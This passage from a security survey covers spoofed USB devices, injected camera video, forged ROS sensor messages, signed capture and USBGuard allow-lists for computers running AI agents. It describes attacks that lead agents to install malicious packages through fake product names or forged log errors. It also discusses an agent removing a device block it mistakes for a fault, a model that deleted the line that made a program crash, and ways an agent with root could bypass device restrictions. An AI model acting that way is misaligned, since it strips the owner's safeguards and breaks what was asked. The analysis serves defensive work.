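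µUSB's narrowness helps against a device that changes its identity. A template for taking pictures has no steps for discovering a new keyboard, so a camera that suddenly offered one would gain nothing from that driver. Values that varied during recording get less protection. If the sensor's length was always 24 during recording, a length of 200 would stop the template. If it varied, µUSB would rely on any limits in the original driver, and Zhang and colleagues concede that a template could inherit a flaw in those limits. They also check that every write goes to a permitted, non-executable address. They have not formally verified the system, and it can't detect a false picture, because the contents of a picture are supposed to vary.

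Neither Termite-2 nor µUSB suits an agent that has just encountered an unfamiliar device, because Termite-2 needs a model that probably does not exist and µUSB needs a working driver. If such a driver exists, an agent would usually be safer using it than writing a replacement, provided it finds the right one.

### When the device's identity selects the software

An agent usually searches for an existing driver by product name, so an attacker can invent a product, put its name in the device's descriptor and publish a malicious library for it. The agent would find a library that matches the name exactly, with instructions also written by the attacker. Installing a Python package can run its code immediately, so a review of the finished driver may come too late.

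Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Anyone can register one of these names and wait for an agent to install the package, so an attacker may not need to control the search. Obscure hardware seems especially risky, because there are fewer real libraries for the model to recommend and a made-up name, such as the product name followed by "-driver", looks plausible.

An attacker could also exploit automatic repair in HEAL, which installs libraries listed as missing in the server's log. A device that could get text into that log could imitate the standard error message for a missing library and name a malicious one. The agent might then install it as routine maintenance, even though nothing in the message looks like an instruction. The approved package list that Kasnesis and colleagues use would block this, unless the operator consented to the new name. All of these attacks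 are inferred from how the systems work.

A false datasheet can do harm without any malicious code. The generator by Fugiel and colleagues accepts an instrument's manual as a PDF, finds the passages about each command and adds them to the model's prompt. If the manual gave too high a voltage limit for a power supply, the model could write a working driver that damages whatever is connected. DS2Agent's verifier would not catch the error, because it takes its expected values from the same datasheet. DS2Agent does record an unexpected chip identifier as a deviation, which may prompt someone to check the part's identity. That check could reveal that a genuine datasheet was used with the wrong chip, but an attacker who supplied both would make the identifiers match.

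Sometimes the operating system chooses the software before the agent does anything. In August 2021 a security researcher known as jonhat showed that plugging in a Razer mouse made Windows download Razer's installer and run it with SYSTEM rights, which exceed those of an ordinary administrator. The installer opened a window for choosing a folder, and from there the user could open a command prompt with the same rights. The flaw was that a standard user could gain control of a highly privileged program by attaching a mouse, even though nothing in the download was malicious.

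A cheap programmable device that copied Razer's vendor and product numbers should have had the same effect. A coding agent that can operate windows on the screen could widen the problem, because it might click through an installer that a person would have questioned. It might also download vendor software that Windows would not have installed automatically, if it read on a web page that the device needed the software.

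## False data from cameras and other sensors

When a camera with a genuine identity and a sound driver sends false pictures, the software that receives them detects no error, because the frames arrive in the right format and at the right rate. The best measurements of this problem come from online identity checks, where someone can use a false picture to open a bank account.

### How false video enters an identity check

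In a remote identity check, a customer opens a web page or an app and looks into the camera, and a company decides whether the face belongs to the right person. The picture usually passes through five steps:

1. Light reaches the sensor, and the camera turns it into digital frames.
2. The driver passes the frames to the operating system, which offers them to the browser or app.
3. The browser or app sends them to the company's server over an encrypted connection.
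4. A liveness test looks for signs that the camera filmed a live person.
5. A face-matching model reduces the face to a list of numbers and compares these with the numbers for a stored picture.

Engineers designed liveness tests for attacks at step 1, in which an impostor wears a mask or holds a photograph up to the camera. In an injection attack (unrelated to prompt injection), the impostor replaces the frames at step 2 or 3. The first working draft of an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), describes two ways to do this. One is to replace the camera, either with a virtual camera, which is a program that the browser detects as a camera and that plays any video the impostor chooses, or with a video capture card or purpose-built device that does the same in hardware. The other is to leave the real camera in place and swap its frames on their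 way to the server.

Both methods require some control over the computer or phone, which an impostor usually has because the device is their own. Encryption at step 3 doesn't help against a virtual camera. As *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) points out, the false frames enter before the secure connection begins.

Tests for masks and photographs miss injected video because they check for traces of a physical object, such as the texture of paper or the glare of a screen. Injected video doesn't pass through the impostor's camera, so it need not contain these traces. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of CLR Labs explained that the best liveness tests easily recognise a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. An impostor can also inject a genuine recording of the victim, which a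 test for computer-generated faces would not flag.

Attacks that reach a genuine sensor through light, sound or radio, such as the optical illusion in *Ghost Attack* (2026), are a separate subject because the sensor correctly records a manipulated signal.

### Detecting a virtual camera

One defence tests the camera's behaviour instead of analysing the picture. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, used a web page to request a series of unusual picture heights and frame rates and to record what the browser reported, what the camera delivered and how long each change took. A physical camera has to reconfigure its hardware, while a virtual one often changes its settings almost instantly or reports a change it hasn't made. In one example, a physical camera took more than fifty times as long as the virtual camera to switch to several of the heights.

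The team works at Verigram, a company that sells identity checks, and used data from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. Camera names helped little because about three-quarters of the attack sessions hid or omitted the name of the software. The trained detector separated attacks from genuine sessions well overall, but at strict settings it rejected too many genuine users to be usable. It rejected 14.6% of genuine users when set to let 10% of virtual cameras through, 68.3% when set to let 1% through, and 91.7% when set to let 0.1% through.

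Kurmankhojayev and colleagues nevertheless describe the false-alarm rate as low. If a bank handled 10,000 sessions, ten of them attacks, the detector at the loosest of these settings would catch about nine attackers and reject about 1,460 genuine customers. The team recommends using it as one layer among several, which seems right, since a rejection could trigger a further check instead of ending the session.

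The data may also make the detector look more accurate than it is. On Linux there were 225 attack sessions and only nine genuine ones, so a model could do well there just by recognising Linux from the way its cameras respond. A hardware device that poses as a camera might escape detection, because it could have the same delays as a real one. Both points are inferences.

### A USB device that posed as a camera

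Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for logging in by face, accepted pictures from external USB cameras. *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (Tsarfati, 2023) describes how researchers at the security company CyberArk exploited this in 2021. Their USB device copied the descriptors of a compatible camera and sent a stored infrared picture of the computer's user, and Windows logged them in. Windows Hello checked only the infrared pictures, so the login worked even though the researchers sent a cartoon character in the colour stream.

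Tsarfati argues that a fake keyboard would not have posed the same risk, because only the user knows the password, whereas anyone can photograph a face. However, according to Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021), the attacker needed physical possession of the computer, custom hardware and an infrared picture of the user. Tsarfati knew of no real attack of this kind.

Microsoft responded in July 2021 by limiting face login to trusted cameras and adding an option to forbid external ones. Tsarfati judged that an attacker could still succeed by duplicating an external camera that the computer already trusted.

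Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security* describes a stronger protection, which isolates the memory that carries frames from the camera to the face-matching program. It requires a compatible camera and firmware that the computer's manufacturer has configured. External cameras are the easiest for an attacker to swap, but Windows Central's *Windows Hello vs Enhanced Sign-in Security* reports that the protection still doesn't support them for face login. Owners who want to log in with one have to turn the protection off, according to Microsoft's *Using third-party fingerprint readers and cameras with Windows Hello*.

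### Random challenges

A service can also ask the customer to do something unpredictable, such as turning their head or covering one eye. A prerecorded video is unlikely to show the right action. A live face swap can follow the instruction because it copies the impostor's movements, but an awkward pose may produce visible errors.

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* with six volunteers in 108 sessions. In 72 of them, one of two face-swap programs replaced the volunteer's face in real time and sent the result through a virtual camera. The team scored the video with an existing deepfake detector not trained on either program. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random attack higher than a random genuine session. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

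The AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and 0.988 when averaged over all the actions. Some of this gain may come from having more video, since the still segment lasted two seconds and each session had at least five actions. The results for single types of action were lower and less consistent:

| Action | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
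| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two tasks in one | 0.932 | 0.867 |

FaceFusion was harder to detect when volunteers covered their faces than when they held still. This is probably because it ran with an option that keeps hands visible in front of the swapped face, although it wasn't tested without that option for comparison. A challenge that exposed older tools can evidently become less useful as the tools improve. There were only six volunteers, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence.

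The attacks were also slower. Genuine users typically completed an action in 3.1 seconds, compared with 4.0 for DeepFaceLive and 3.6 for FaceFusion. Much of the delay may come from processing the video, so a faster computer would presumably shorten it. The complete system missed two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions.

ISO/IEC's draft recommends that the server choose the challenges, and gives more than a hundred possible sequences as an example of enough variety. Six different actions can be arranged in 720 orders. But an attacker could record six short clips and play them in whatever order the server requests, so the number of sequences overstates the difficulty of an attack unless the system also looks for the joins between clips.

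An AI agent checking a webcam may have nobody to ask, but the draft also covers challenges to the camera itself, such as changing the focus and checking that the picture changes to match. An agent could also switch on a lamp and check that the room gets brighter. A device playing a recording would fail this test, but one that alters live video could imitate the change if it detected the command in time. This use by agents is an inference that none of these studies tested.

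### What the standards test

The European standards body CEN published the technical specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), for provisional use, with an initial validity of three years. It is the starting point for the international standard ISO/IEC 25456. The test laboratory iBeta expects that standard in 2027, according to its sponsored post in Biometric Update, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

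Under the ISO/IEC draft, a laboratory tries at least ten types of attack. If one gets through and the laboratory can repeat it, the system has an exploitable vulnerability. The laboratory then scores how much time, expertise and equipment the attack required, and the attack counts against the system only if it was no harder than the test level allows. A pass means the laboratory found no sufficiently easy attack, but it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. The draft also suggests failing a system that rejects too many genuine users, giving 15% as an example limit. Only the loosest of the three Verigram settings would meet that limit.

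Neither document covers the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms, such as chips that store secret keys. This gap is significant because the draft states that an application has no guarantee its data came from a trusted camera, and that defences against injection usually depend on cryptography. A laboratory can credit a system whose cryptography blocks an attack, but the standard doesn't require the laboratory to examine how well the maker implemented the cryptography.

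The frequency of these attacks is much less clear. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* repeats a forecast of more than 4 billion attacks by 2028. This is a projection rather than a count, and it comes from a market report and buyer's guide that Biometric Update co-produced. The Verigram data can't provide a rate either, because the round total of 30,000 genuine sessions suggests that the team chose their proportion.

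### Who may publish a robot's sensor readings

Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of software tools that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. Its programs, called nodes, exchange messages on named channels called topics. A camera's node might publish frames on one topic while an arm's node publishes joint positions on another. Any node that needs the data subscribes to the relevant topic.

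In the original ROS, the central program that connected nodes required no authentication, and messages were not encrypted. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), this made false messages trivial to inject. ROS 2 uses separate communication software called DDS. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that, by default, DDS still lets any participant join without proving its identity. Developers can change this with SROS 2, a set of security tools that gives each node a certificate, encrypts messages and restricts which nodes may publish on each topic.

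With SROS 2 switched on, a stranger on the network can't simply publish false camera frames. But this protection depends on keeping the keys secret. The quadruped survey cites a 2025 demonstration in which a tampered copy of the SROS 2 tools stole the keys, so an attacker could impersonate a node.

In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran malicious code beside a robot's own software and changed messages before SROS 2 signed them, so they didn't need to steal any keys. They repeated a task on a real robot arm 100 times with SROS 2 and 100 times without it. In every trial, the arm made unauthorised movements while the operator's display showed the intended task. SROS 2 worked as designed, but it authenticates the node that sends a message and cannot check whether the reading is true. We can infer that a malicious sensor would defeat SROS 2 in the same way, because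 its readings would already be false when the node signed them.

The team then tested whether four automatic checks, which it built itself, could spot the forged joint readings:

| Check | Plain simulator readings that passed | Refined forgeries that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Values stay within normal limits | 97% | 98% |
| Velocity agrees with the change in position | 11% | 100% |
| Small vibrations are related across joints | 5% | 95% |
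| Readings change over time as on a real arm | 13% | 87% |

Three of the four checks caught most of the plain simulator data, so they are useful against a careless attacker. They failed against the refined version because its readings all described the same imaginary movement and so agreed with each other. The camera test was more limited because the team forged only a picture of the finished task and considered live video from several cameras impractical to fake.

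Shen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already placed code on the robot's computer, for example in a ready-made software package. They counted about 7.6 million downloads of ROS packages from outside the main verified publishers, roughly a tenth of the total. Malicious code could spread through such packages, but the researchers found no evidence that these ones were malicious.

### Comparing independent sensors

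The verifier in that experiment had no trusted sensor of its own. A separate camera pointed at the arm and connected to another computer would probably have revealed the arm's wrong movement. Two sensors are independent only if an attacker has to compromise each separately. Joint position and motor torque readings aren't independent when both come from the same arm through the same program, and neither are two identical cameras with the same firmware flaw.

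A system that compares sensors also has to allow for normal error. If two ordinary thermometers can differ by 2 degrees, the system has to accept that difference, and an attacker who controls one of them can shift its reading by about as much without being detected. A larger disagreement shows that something is wrong, but with only two sensors the system can't tell which one is wrong.

If the system stops whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker who controls one of them can stop it at will. Shen and colleagues list this as a separate goal of their attack, in which abnormal readings make a verifier reject good work or halt the process. Stopping is usually the safer error for a robot arm, but it may not be for a cooling system. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what the machine should do when it can't trust its readings.

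### Signing pictures inside the camera

A digital signature can protect a picture on its way from the camera to the model. *Solutions to Deepfakes* (2024) describes a method in which the manufacturer gives each camera a secret key and registers a matching public key. The camera computes a hash of each picture and signs the hash with the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check that the picture came from that camera and that nobody has changed it since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for attaching such signatures to media.

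A signature protects data only after it is signed. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that signing software on a computer can't verify that its pixels came from the real sensor, so it will also sign an injected stream. The paper proposes securing the connection between the sensor and the processor. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) proposes signing even earlier, on a chip placed directly after the converter that turns the sensor's electrical signal into numbers.

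Even a perfectly placed signature doesn't show that the scene was real. In an example from *Solutions to Deepfakes*, someone photographs a deepfake with a camera app that supports C2PA, and the photograph passes verification. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that C2PA was not designed to determine authenticity and that its protection against changes does not cover some parts of a file.

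A live sensor raises further problems. An old signed picture remains valid, so an attacker could replay it. Shen and colleagues therefore propose including in every signed reading a counter that only increases. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that compressing or converting a picture breaks the match with its hash. An agent would therefore have to check the signature before resizing a frame for the model. If replaceable firmware controls the key, altered firmware could sign anything, so the computer would also need attestation of the firmware.

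Few owners can yet use cryptographic proof from a camera's firmware as a defence. The experts Biometric Update cites consider it technically possible but don't expect it to become mandatory soon, and many consumer cameras remain unprotected.

Where signed capture works, the attacker has to put something false in front of the lens. Identity checks already use liveness tests to detect this, but those tests look for a living face, so they wouldn't reveal that a robot's camera was pointing at a photograph of an empty workbench. A second camera at a different angle might reveal the photograph.

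## Device allow-lists

By default, a computer accepts any USB device it has a driver for. With an allow-list, the owner names the devices the computer may use, and the operating system refuses all others. Like the static block in NetInjectBench, the refusal doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so an instruction hidden in a product name can't change it. But the operating system identifies each device mostly from data that the device sends.

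### How Linux holds a device back

Linux normally authorises every USB device and makes its interfaces available at once. *Authorizing (or not) your USB devices to connect to the system* (Perez-Gonzalez, 2007) explains how to change this. For each USB controller, an administrator can set `authorized_default` to 0. Linux still detects a new device and reads its descriptors, but doesn't configure it, so no driver can use its functions. The device stays unconfigured until a program with root (full administrator) rights sets the device's `authorized` value to 1. If the administrator sets the default to 2, Linux authorises only devices on internal ports, which might suit a robot with cameras wired inside its body.

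An administrator can also authorise interfaces one at a time. With the LifeCam Show, for example, Linux could allow the video and audio interfaces and block the keyboard interface. The camera would still work, but its button would presumably stop working.

Judging from the order of events, an unauthorised device can still exploit a flaw in the code that reads its descriptors, and its product name may still reach an agent that lists the attached hardware.

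### How USBGuard evaluates its rules

USBGuard is a free Linux program that decides which devices to authorise from a file of rules. When someone plugs in a device, USBGuard goes through the rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches. Each rule begins with one of three words:

- `allow` authorises the device and its interfaces.
- `block` leaves the device unauthorised but visible, so that someone can authorise it later.
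- `reject` also removes the device from the system, and someone has to plug it in again before it reappears.

If no rule matches, USBGuard blocks the device by default, and a desktop program can then prompt the user for a decision. An administrator can change this default to `allow`, but the manual advises against listing bad devices and admitting everything else.

On a computer running an AI agent, `reject` has an advantage over `block` because it should also remove the text supplied by the device from the hardware list. That text may still reach the agent through USBGuard's audit log, which includes serial numbers unless the administrator sets an option to hide them. This is an inference from the settings.

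### A policy with one rule

The USBGuard manual gives a complete policy that consists of a single line:

`allow with-interface equals { 08:*:* }`

The code 08 is the interface class for storage, and the asterisks accept any subtype. The important word is `equals`, which requires the device's interfaces to be exactly those in the brackets. The alternative, `one-of`, requires only at least one of them. The table compares the two.

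| Device | Interfaces it reports | Result with `equals` | Result with `one-of` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest storage stick | 08:06:50 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Stick with a hidden keyboard | 08:06:50 and 03:01:01 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Keyboard in a stick's case | 03:01:01 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Stick that reconnects as a keyboard | 08:06:50, later 03:01:01 | Allowed, then blocked | Allowed, then blocked |

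In the second row, `equals` blocks the whole stick, including its storage. The third row describes the devices that FIN7 sent by post, which this rule would have stopped.

The operating system assigns drivers according to the interfaces a device reports, so a device gains little by misreporting them. A BadUSB stick that declares only storage passes a storage-only rule but gets no keyboard driver. For this reason, according to USBGuard, a device can't satisfy a properly written interface rule and then use a forbidden interface. This doesn't protect against a false vendor number or name, because the operating system gives an impostor the same access as the product it copies.

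The rule allows any plain storage stick, whoever owns it. It therefore doesn't stop an employee from copying files to one, or an agent from reading a document with hidden instructions from one. If it's the whole policy, it's also too strict for most computers. By default, USBGuard applies its rules to devices already attached when it starts, so this policy would block the owner's USB keyboard. It would probably also block any external hub, along with everything plugged into it.

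A small mistake in a rule can undo its purpose. Another example in the manual is meant to allow a device that is only a keyboard, if the computer has no other authorised keyboard. But the rule uses `one-of`, so by the manual's definition it also allows a device that combines a keyboard with storage. On a robot without a keyboard, the rule would allow the first keyboard an attacker plugged in.

### Adding the serial number, hash and port

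The owner can narrow the policy to one particular stick. The numbers in this version are invented:

```
allow 1234:5678 serial "0001234567" hash "..." via-port "1-2" with-interface equals { 08:*:* }
reject via-port "1-2"
```

The first line allows a device only if it meets every condition. The second blocks anything else in that port. If the lines were reversed, USBGuard would block the owner's stick too, because it stops at the first matching rule.

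| Condition | What it stops | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor and product ID | Other models that report their own numbers | Any storage device that reports these two numbers |
| Serial number | Another genuine stick of the same model | A device programmed with the same serial number |
| Descriptor hash | A device that differs anywhere in the hashed data | An exact copy of that data |
| Port | A copy plugged in anywhere else | A copy in the right port, once someone has removed the original |

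The hash is the most specific of the conditions that describe the device itself. USBGuard computes it from the device's attributes and descriptors, so it would detect a stick whose altered firmware reported an extra interface. However, the hash involves no secret. A copy that sends the same data as the original has the same hash, so the attacker doesn't have to break the hash function. Any computer the stick has been plugged into could have recorded that data. CyberArk's researchers copied a camera's descriptors in much the same way to get past Windows Hello.

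Perez-Gonzalez recommends cryptographic certificates instead of trusting descriptors. He also sketches a simpler check that looks for a secret file on a storage stick. This check has to authorise the stick before it can read the file, which suggests that a hidden keyboard would have a moment to type. A signed device identity would be a better test because it relies on a key that a copied device doesn't have.

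A device can't misreport its port, however, because the computer determines it. USBGuard's `generate-policy` command therefore writes a rule for each device attached at the time and, by default, ties those without a serial number, such as the LifeCam Show, to their current port. According to USBGuard, this makes the rule harder to bypass because the real device will occupy that port most of the time. An attacker would have to unplug the real camera, and its owner might notice.

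This protection may not extend to devices approved later, because USBGuard by default leaves the port out of the device-specific rules it generates. A separate setting controls this. Port numbers can also change on some computers after a restart. When a rule must tie a device to one place, the manual suggests using the hash of the parent device, such as a hub, but two hubs of the same model might well have the same hash.

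The full rule also limits what an attacker can do by reprogramming an approved camera. To add a keyboard, the camera would have to reconnect with a different set of interfaces, and USBGuard would block it. Altered firmware that keeps the original descriptors would still pass and could send false pictures. If the genuine camera already has a keyboard interface for its button, as the LifeCam Show does, the altered firmware could also send keystrokes through it without changing the descriptors. These are inferences from how the rules work.

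### Other ways to decide what a device may do

Windows applies device restrictions when it installs a device's driver. According to Microsoft's *Manage Device Installation with Group Policy*, an administrator can allow or prevent installation for a particular device, a model or compatible type, a setup class such as printers, or removable devices in general. By default, any setting that prevents installation overrides every setting that allows it. A ban on removable devices would therefore also block a USB stick that the administrator had explicitly allowed.

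An optional policy gives the more specific setting priority, so an approved USB stick works despite a general ban. Microsoft recommends this order where it's available. For a device with several functions, the administrator has to list the identifiers of every function, or the installation may unexpectedly fail or succeed.

According to Apple's *Allow USB and other accessories to connect to your Mac*, Mac laptops with Apple processors running macOS 13 or later require the user's approval by default before a new accessory connects. The user can change this setting to require approval every time, accept accessories automatically while the Mac is unlocked, or always accept them. Apple says a refused accessory can still draw power but can't access data. Some hardware is exempt, including power adapters, approved hubs and most displays.

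Such a prompt helps only if the user can tell whether the device is what it seems. *The Impostor Among US(B)* (Dumitru, Wabnitz and colleagues, 2022) describes GoodUSB, a research system from 2015 that shows a menu when someone plugs in a device, asks which function they expect, and loads only the drivers for that function. A person who selects "storage" for a stick would deny it a keyboard driver, even without knowing that the stick contained a keyboard.

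USBFILTER, from 2016, checks individual packets of USB data. Its rules can allow or block a device's individual interfaces and restrict which programs may communicate with the device. On a computer with an agent, such a rule could let only the MCP server use the camera. This use is an inference, and the rule wouldn't help if the MCP server were compromised.

### A device that answers for another

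All of these systems assume that data attributed to an approved device came from that device. Dumitru and colleagues showed that this isn't always true when several devices share a hub.

A computer polls its USB devices in turn. In USB 1.x and 2.0, each request normally goes to every device on the hub and includes the address of the one that should answer. The reply carries no address, so the computer attributes it to whichever device it has just polled. A malicious device on the same hub can read the request and answer before the genuine device does. When the genuine device also answers, some hubs pass on the first reply and ignore the second, which lets the false data through. Others detect the collision and send an error. The USB 2.0 standard permits both behaviours.

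The researchers call this off-path injection, because the malicious device isn't on the path between the genuine device and the computer. They built two malicious devices from programmable chips, one for USB 1.x and one for USB 2.0, and connected each to a hub beside a genuine keyboard or storage stick. For most of the hubs, they also placed an analyser between the hub and the computer to record how the traffic was attributed.

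| Type of hub | Tested | Allowed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Separate USB 2.0 hub | 13 | 10 |
| USB 2.0 hub built into a motherboard | 3 | 3 |
| USB 3.x hub | 13 | 1 |

Of the 29 hubs, 14 (48%) were vulnerable. Over half of the hubs tested were USB 2.0, so the percentage isn't an estimate for hubs in general. The motherboard results are more worrying than the small sample suggests, because a computer with a hub built into its motherboard can be vulnerable even if its owner never buys a hub. Every attack failed on ports that connect directly to the main USB controller, because the controller doesn't broadcast requests to all of them.

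In the first of two attacks, a device that identified itself as a mouse sent keystrokes that appeared to come from the real keyboard and opened a command window on a Windows computer. It could also block the real keyboard's input. In the second, a device that identified itself as a serial adapter replaced the contents of a file while the computer was reading it from a storage stick. The same method also altered the start-up menu of a Linux system on a stick, but this required detailed knowledge of what the stick would send and when.

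The researchers then repeated the attacks against five products that restrict USB devices: USBGuard, GoodUSB, USBFILTER, USB-Lock-RP and the USB filter in Oracle's VirtualBox. They approved the genuine device and, where the product allowed it, explicitly blocked the malicious one. The attacks bypassed all five products. With USBGuard, they worked whether the rule was `block` or `reject`. Both rules change how Linux treats the device but leave it wired to the hub, so it can still receive and answer requests.

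Dumitru and colleagues conclude that injection can bypass any allow-list policy in the computer's USB software, which follows from how injection works wherever the hub is vulnerable. Better device recognition wouldn't help, because the malicious device can stay silent while the computer checks the genuine one and start injecting afterwards. This applies even if the check measures the genuine device's timing or electromagnetic emissions.

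The attack requires a malicious device on the right part of the USB network. For USB 2.0 traffic, that device must be no more hubs away from the computer than the device it impersonates. The attack doesn't work on data sent at USB 3.x speeds, because USB 3.x doesn't broadcast its requests. The tests covered only keyboards and storage, so it is an inference that the attack could also inject false camera images or motor readings.

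Blocking a device's data proved easier than replacing it. Even on hubs that detect collisions, the malicious device can cause a collision each time the genuine device responds, so the response is lost. This worked with nearly all the hubs, although some gave USB 1.x devices separate channels that prevented it. On a robot, an attacker could presumably use this to block a sensor's data without getting past any allow-list rule.

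The best protection is to change the wiring. An owner can connect important devices directly to the main controller's ports, or use a hub that detects collisions. Such a hub stops false data but doesn't prevent the loss of genuine data. The team contacted 13 companies about the flaw. Nine received the full report, and three of these replied that they weren't concerned, one because it had discontinued its product.

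### Removing drivers for absent hardware

A device list restricts which hardware may connect, but the computer still holds thousands of drivers for hardware it doesn't have. Hu, Lee and Peinado (2023), in *Hacksaw*, describe a tool that removes the unneeded ones, which amounts to an allow-list for drivers. It works in four steps:

1. It finds the drivers in the Linux source code by looking for their lists of supported hardware IDs.
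2. It maps which other parts of the kernel, the core of the operating system, depend on each driver.
3. It starts the target computer and records the hardware attached to it.
4. It removes every driver that matches nothing on that record, then any code that can't work without a removed driver or that only removed code uses.

Hu and colleagues tried this with 12 versions of Linux on seven types of virtual machine. On average, Hacksaw removed 45% of the separately stored kernel modules and 30% of the functions built into the kernel. This eliminated 47.4% of the known driver and module vulnerabilities. The share ranged from 10.7% to 57.4%, and was lower for cloud versions, from which experts had already removed many drivers. Seven common applications still ran normally, and the few failures in a larger set of tests occurred where a test expected a removed driver.

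The researchers considered attacks by an ordinary program on the computer that exploits a kernel flaw, rather than attacks by a hostile device. Of 39 removable flaws with published attack details, they judged that such a program could potentially trigger 29 without the relevant hardware being present. A spoofed device might supply the missing hardware for some of the other ten, so removing drivers could be even more useful against hostile devices. A device that copied an obscure product's ID numbers to reach its faulty driver would fail because the driver would be gone.

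That benefit is an inference, and the reductions would probably be smaller on real robots. The virtual machines had no USB devices, but a robot with cameras, motor adapters and a keyboard would need to keep the drivers for all of them. Its keyboard driver would also work with a hidden keyboard. The hardware record is also vulnerable because if a malicious device were attached during the third step, its driver would be added to the approved list.

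### Who controls the list

A coding agent that sets up hardware has a reason to change the allow-list even without an attacker's prompting. If a new camera doesn't respond because USBGuard has blocked it, the agent may diagnose the block as the fault and remove it. The model that Kasnesis and colleagues tested did something similar when it repaired a crashing program by deleting the line that caused the crash.

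By default, only root can give USBGuard commands. An administrator can grant other accounts narrower permissions, and the documentation offers an example that it calls reasonably safe. This example would be too generous for an agent. It withholds general control of the policy but lets the account change the authorisation of devices, which according to USBGuard includes permanent changes to their individual rules. By inference, an agent with these permissions could approve any device for good. A more suitable file would let it see devices and rules without changing them:

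```
Devices=list listen
Policy=list
```

These limits have no effect on an agent with root rights. It could edit the rule file, stop USBGuard, bypass it by setting a device's `authorized` value to 1, or reinstall a driver that Hacksaw had removed. Li and colleagues found that a coding agent has all its user's rights by default, so the list is only as secure as that user's account. For the list to restrict the agent, the owner has to run the agent under an account that has no administrator rights and no way to obtain them.

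Windows has a setting that exempts administrators from all device restrictions. It's off by default, but an agent with administrator rights could presumably turn it on. On a Mac, an agent that controls the screen might be able to click "Allow" in the prompt. Both claims about agents are inferences, as neither Microsoft's nor Apple's documentation discusses agents.

A person has to approve new devices. The agent can prepare the request, but the person should check it against the physical device and a purchase record instead of relying on the agent's summary.

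### Devices attached at start-up

When USBGuard starts, it evaluates its rules for every device that is already attached. Until then, Linux authorises every device by default, so a hidden keyboard plugged in before the computer starts may have a short time to type. Perez-Gonzalez's example has a similar gap, because the restriction takes effect only when a start-up script runs. An administrator can shorten this gap by changing the default earlier in the start-up process, but no rule in the operating system can stop a malicious USB stick that the computer boots from.

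An optional setting restores the USB controllers' earlier state when USBGuard stops, and that state is usually permissive. According to the documentation, an attacker could therefore bypass the policy by making USBGuard shut down, possibly with a USB device.

The first policy needs the most care because the `generate-policy` command allows every device attached when it is run. A malicious device already attached gets its own rule, with its serial number and hash, and USBGuard will treat it as approved until someone removes that rule. The manual recommends reviewing the rules before using them. Generating them with only known devices attached, and having a person run the command instead of the agent, would be safer still.

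### The cost for robots and laboratories

A finished robot is well suited to an allow-list because its hardware rarely changes. The rules can be strict, and any new keyboard is suspicious. Tying devices to ports may also be convenient, since two arms with the same serial chip can be hard to tell apart otherwise. The main drawback is the delay when a part breaks. A replacement camera with a different serial number won't work until someone approves it, and the robot may be far from anyone who has the authority to do so. An owner can reduce the delay by approving spare parts in advance.

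A strict rule can also cause a failure. If a motor controller briefly disconnects and returns with a different port number, USBGuard will refuse it, possibly in the middle of a movement. The designer has to make sure the machine stops safely in that case, as with any other lost sensor or motor.

Laboratories vary more. The Berkeley laboratory that Zhu and colleagues mention has 28 devices. If it replaced each one once a year, it would need a new rule about every 13 days, which is a small burden. A workshop that builds its own electronics would have much more trouble. Some hobby boards appear as a storage drive while they receive a new program and as a serial device afterwards, so each needs two rules. A program that changes the board's descriptors also changes its hash. People who have to approve the same board many times a day will probably stop reading the prompts or turn the list off.

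For such a workshop, rules based on device function are more practical than rules for individual devices. The policy could allow storage and serial devices and block anything with a keyboard or network interface. This would stop a hidden keyboard without requiring a new rule for every board, but it would accept any spoofed sensor of a permitted type. The workshop could instead connect unfamiliar hardware only to a separate computer that holds no valuable files or passwords, and keep a strict allow-list on the computers that control motors.

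USBGuard can also restrict a rule to certain hours. A laboratory could admit new devices only during the working day, when someone is there to see them. A device that reconnected under a new identity at night, while an unattended agent was running, would not be admitted until morning. The manual describes the time check as part of evaluating a rule, so the check probably wouldn't disconnect a device admitted earlier in the day.

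If a Mac laptop has been locked for more than three days, a camera that disconnects may not work again until someone unlocks the computer. An administrator can avoid this by setting the Mac to always allow accessories, but it would then also accept a stranger's device.

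## Direct memory access and proof of a device's identity

A USB device that copies an approved device's descriptors gets a driver, and it can do only what that driver allows. An expansion card or Thunderbolt device that passes the same kind of check can also read and write the computer's memory. Two further defences therefore matter more for this hardware than for an ordinary webcam: confining the device to part of the memory, and requiring it to prove its identity with a secret that a copy doesn't have.

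### How a device reads memory

PCI Express (PCIe) is the internal connection between a computer's memory and its network cards, storage drives and GPUs (the processors that run most large AI models). To read memory, a PCIe device sends a packet containing an address and receives the data in another packet. To write, it sends an address and the new data. The main processor takes no part in either exchange, which makes transfers faster. According to *Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, 2019), a fast network card can transfer up to 60 million packets a second.

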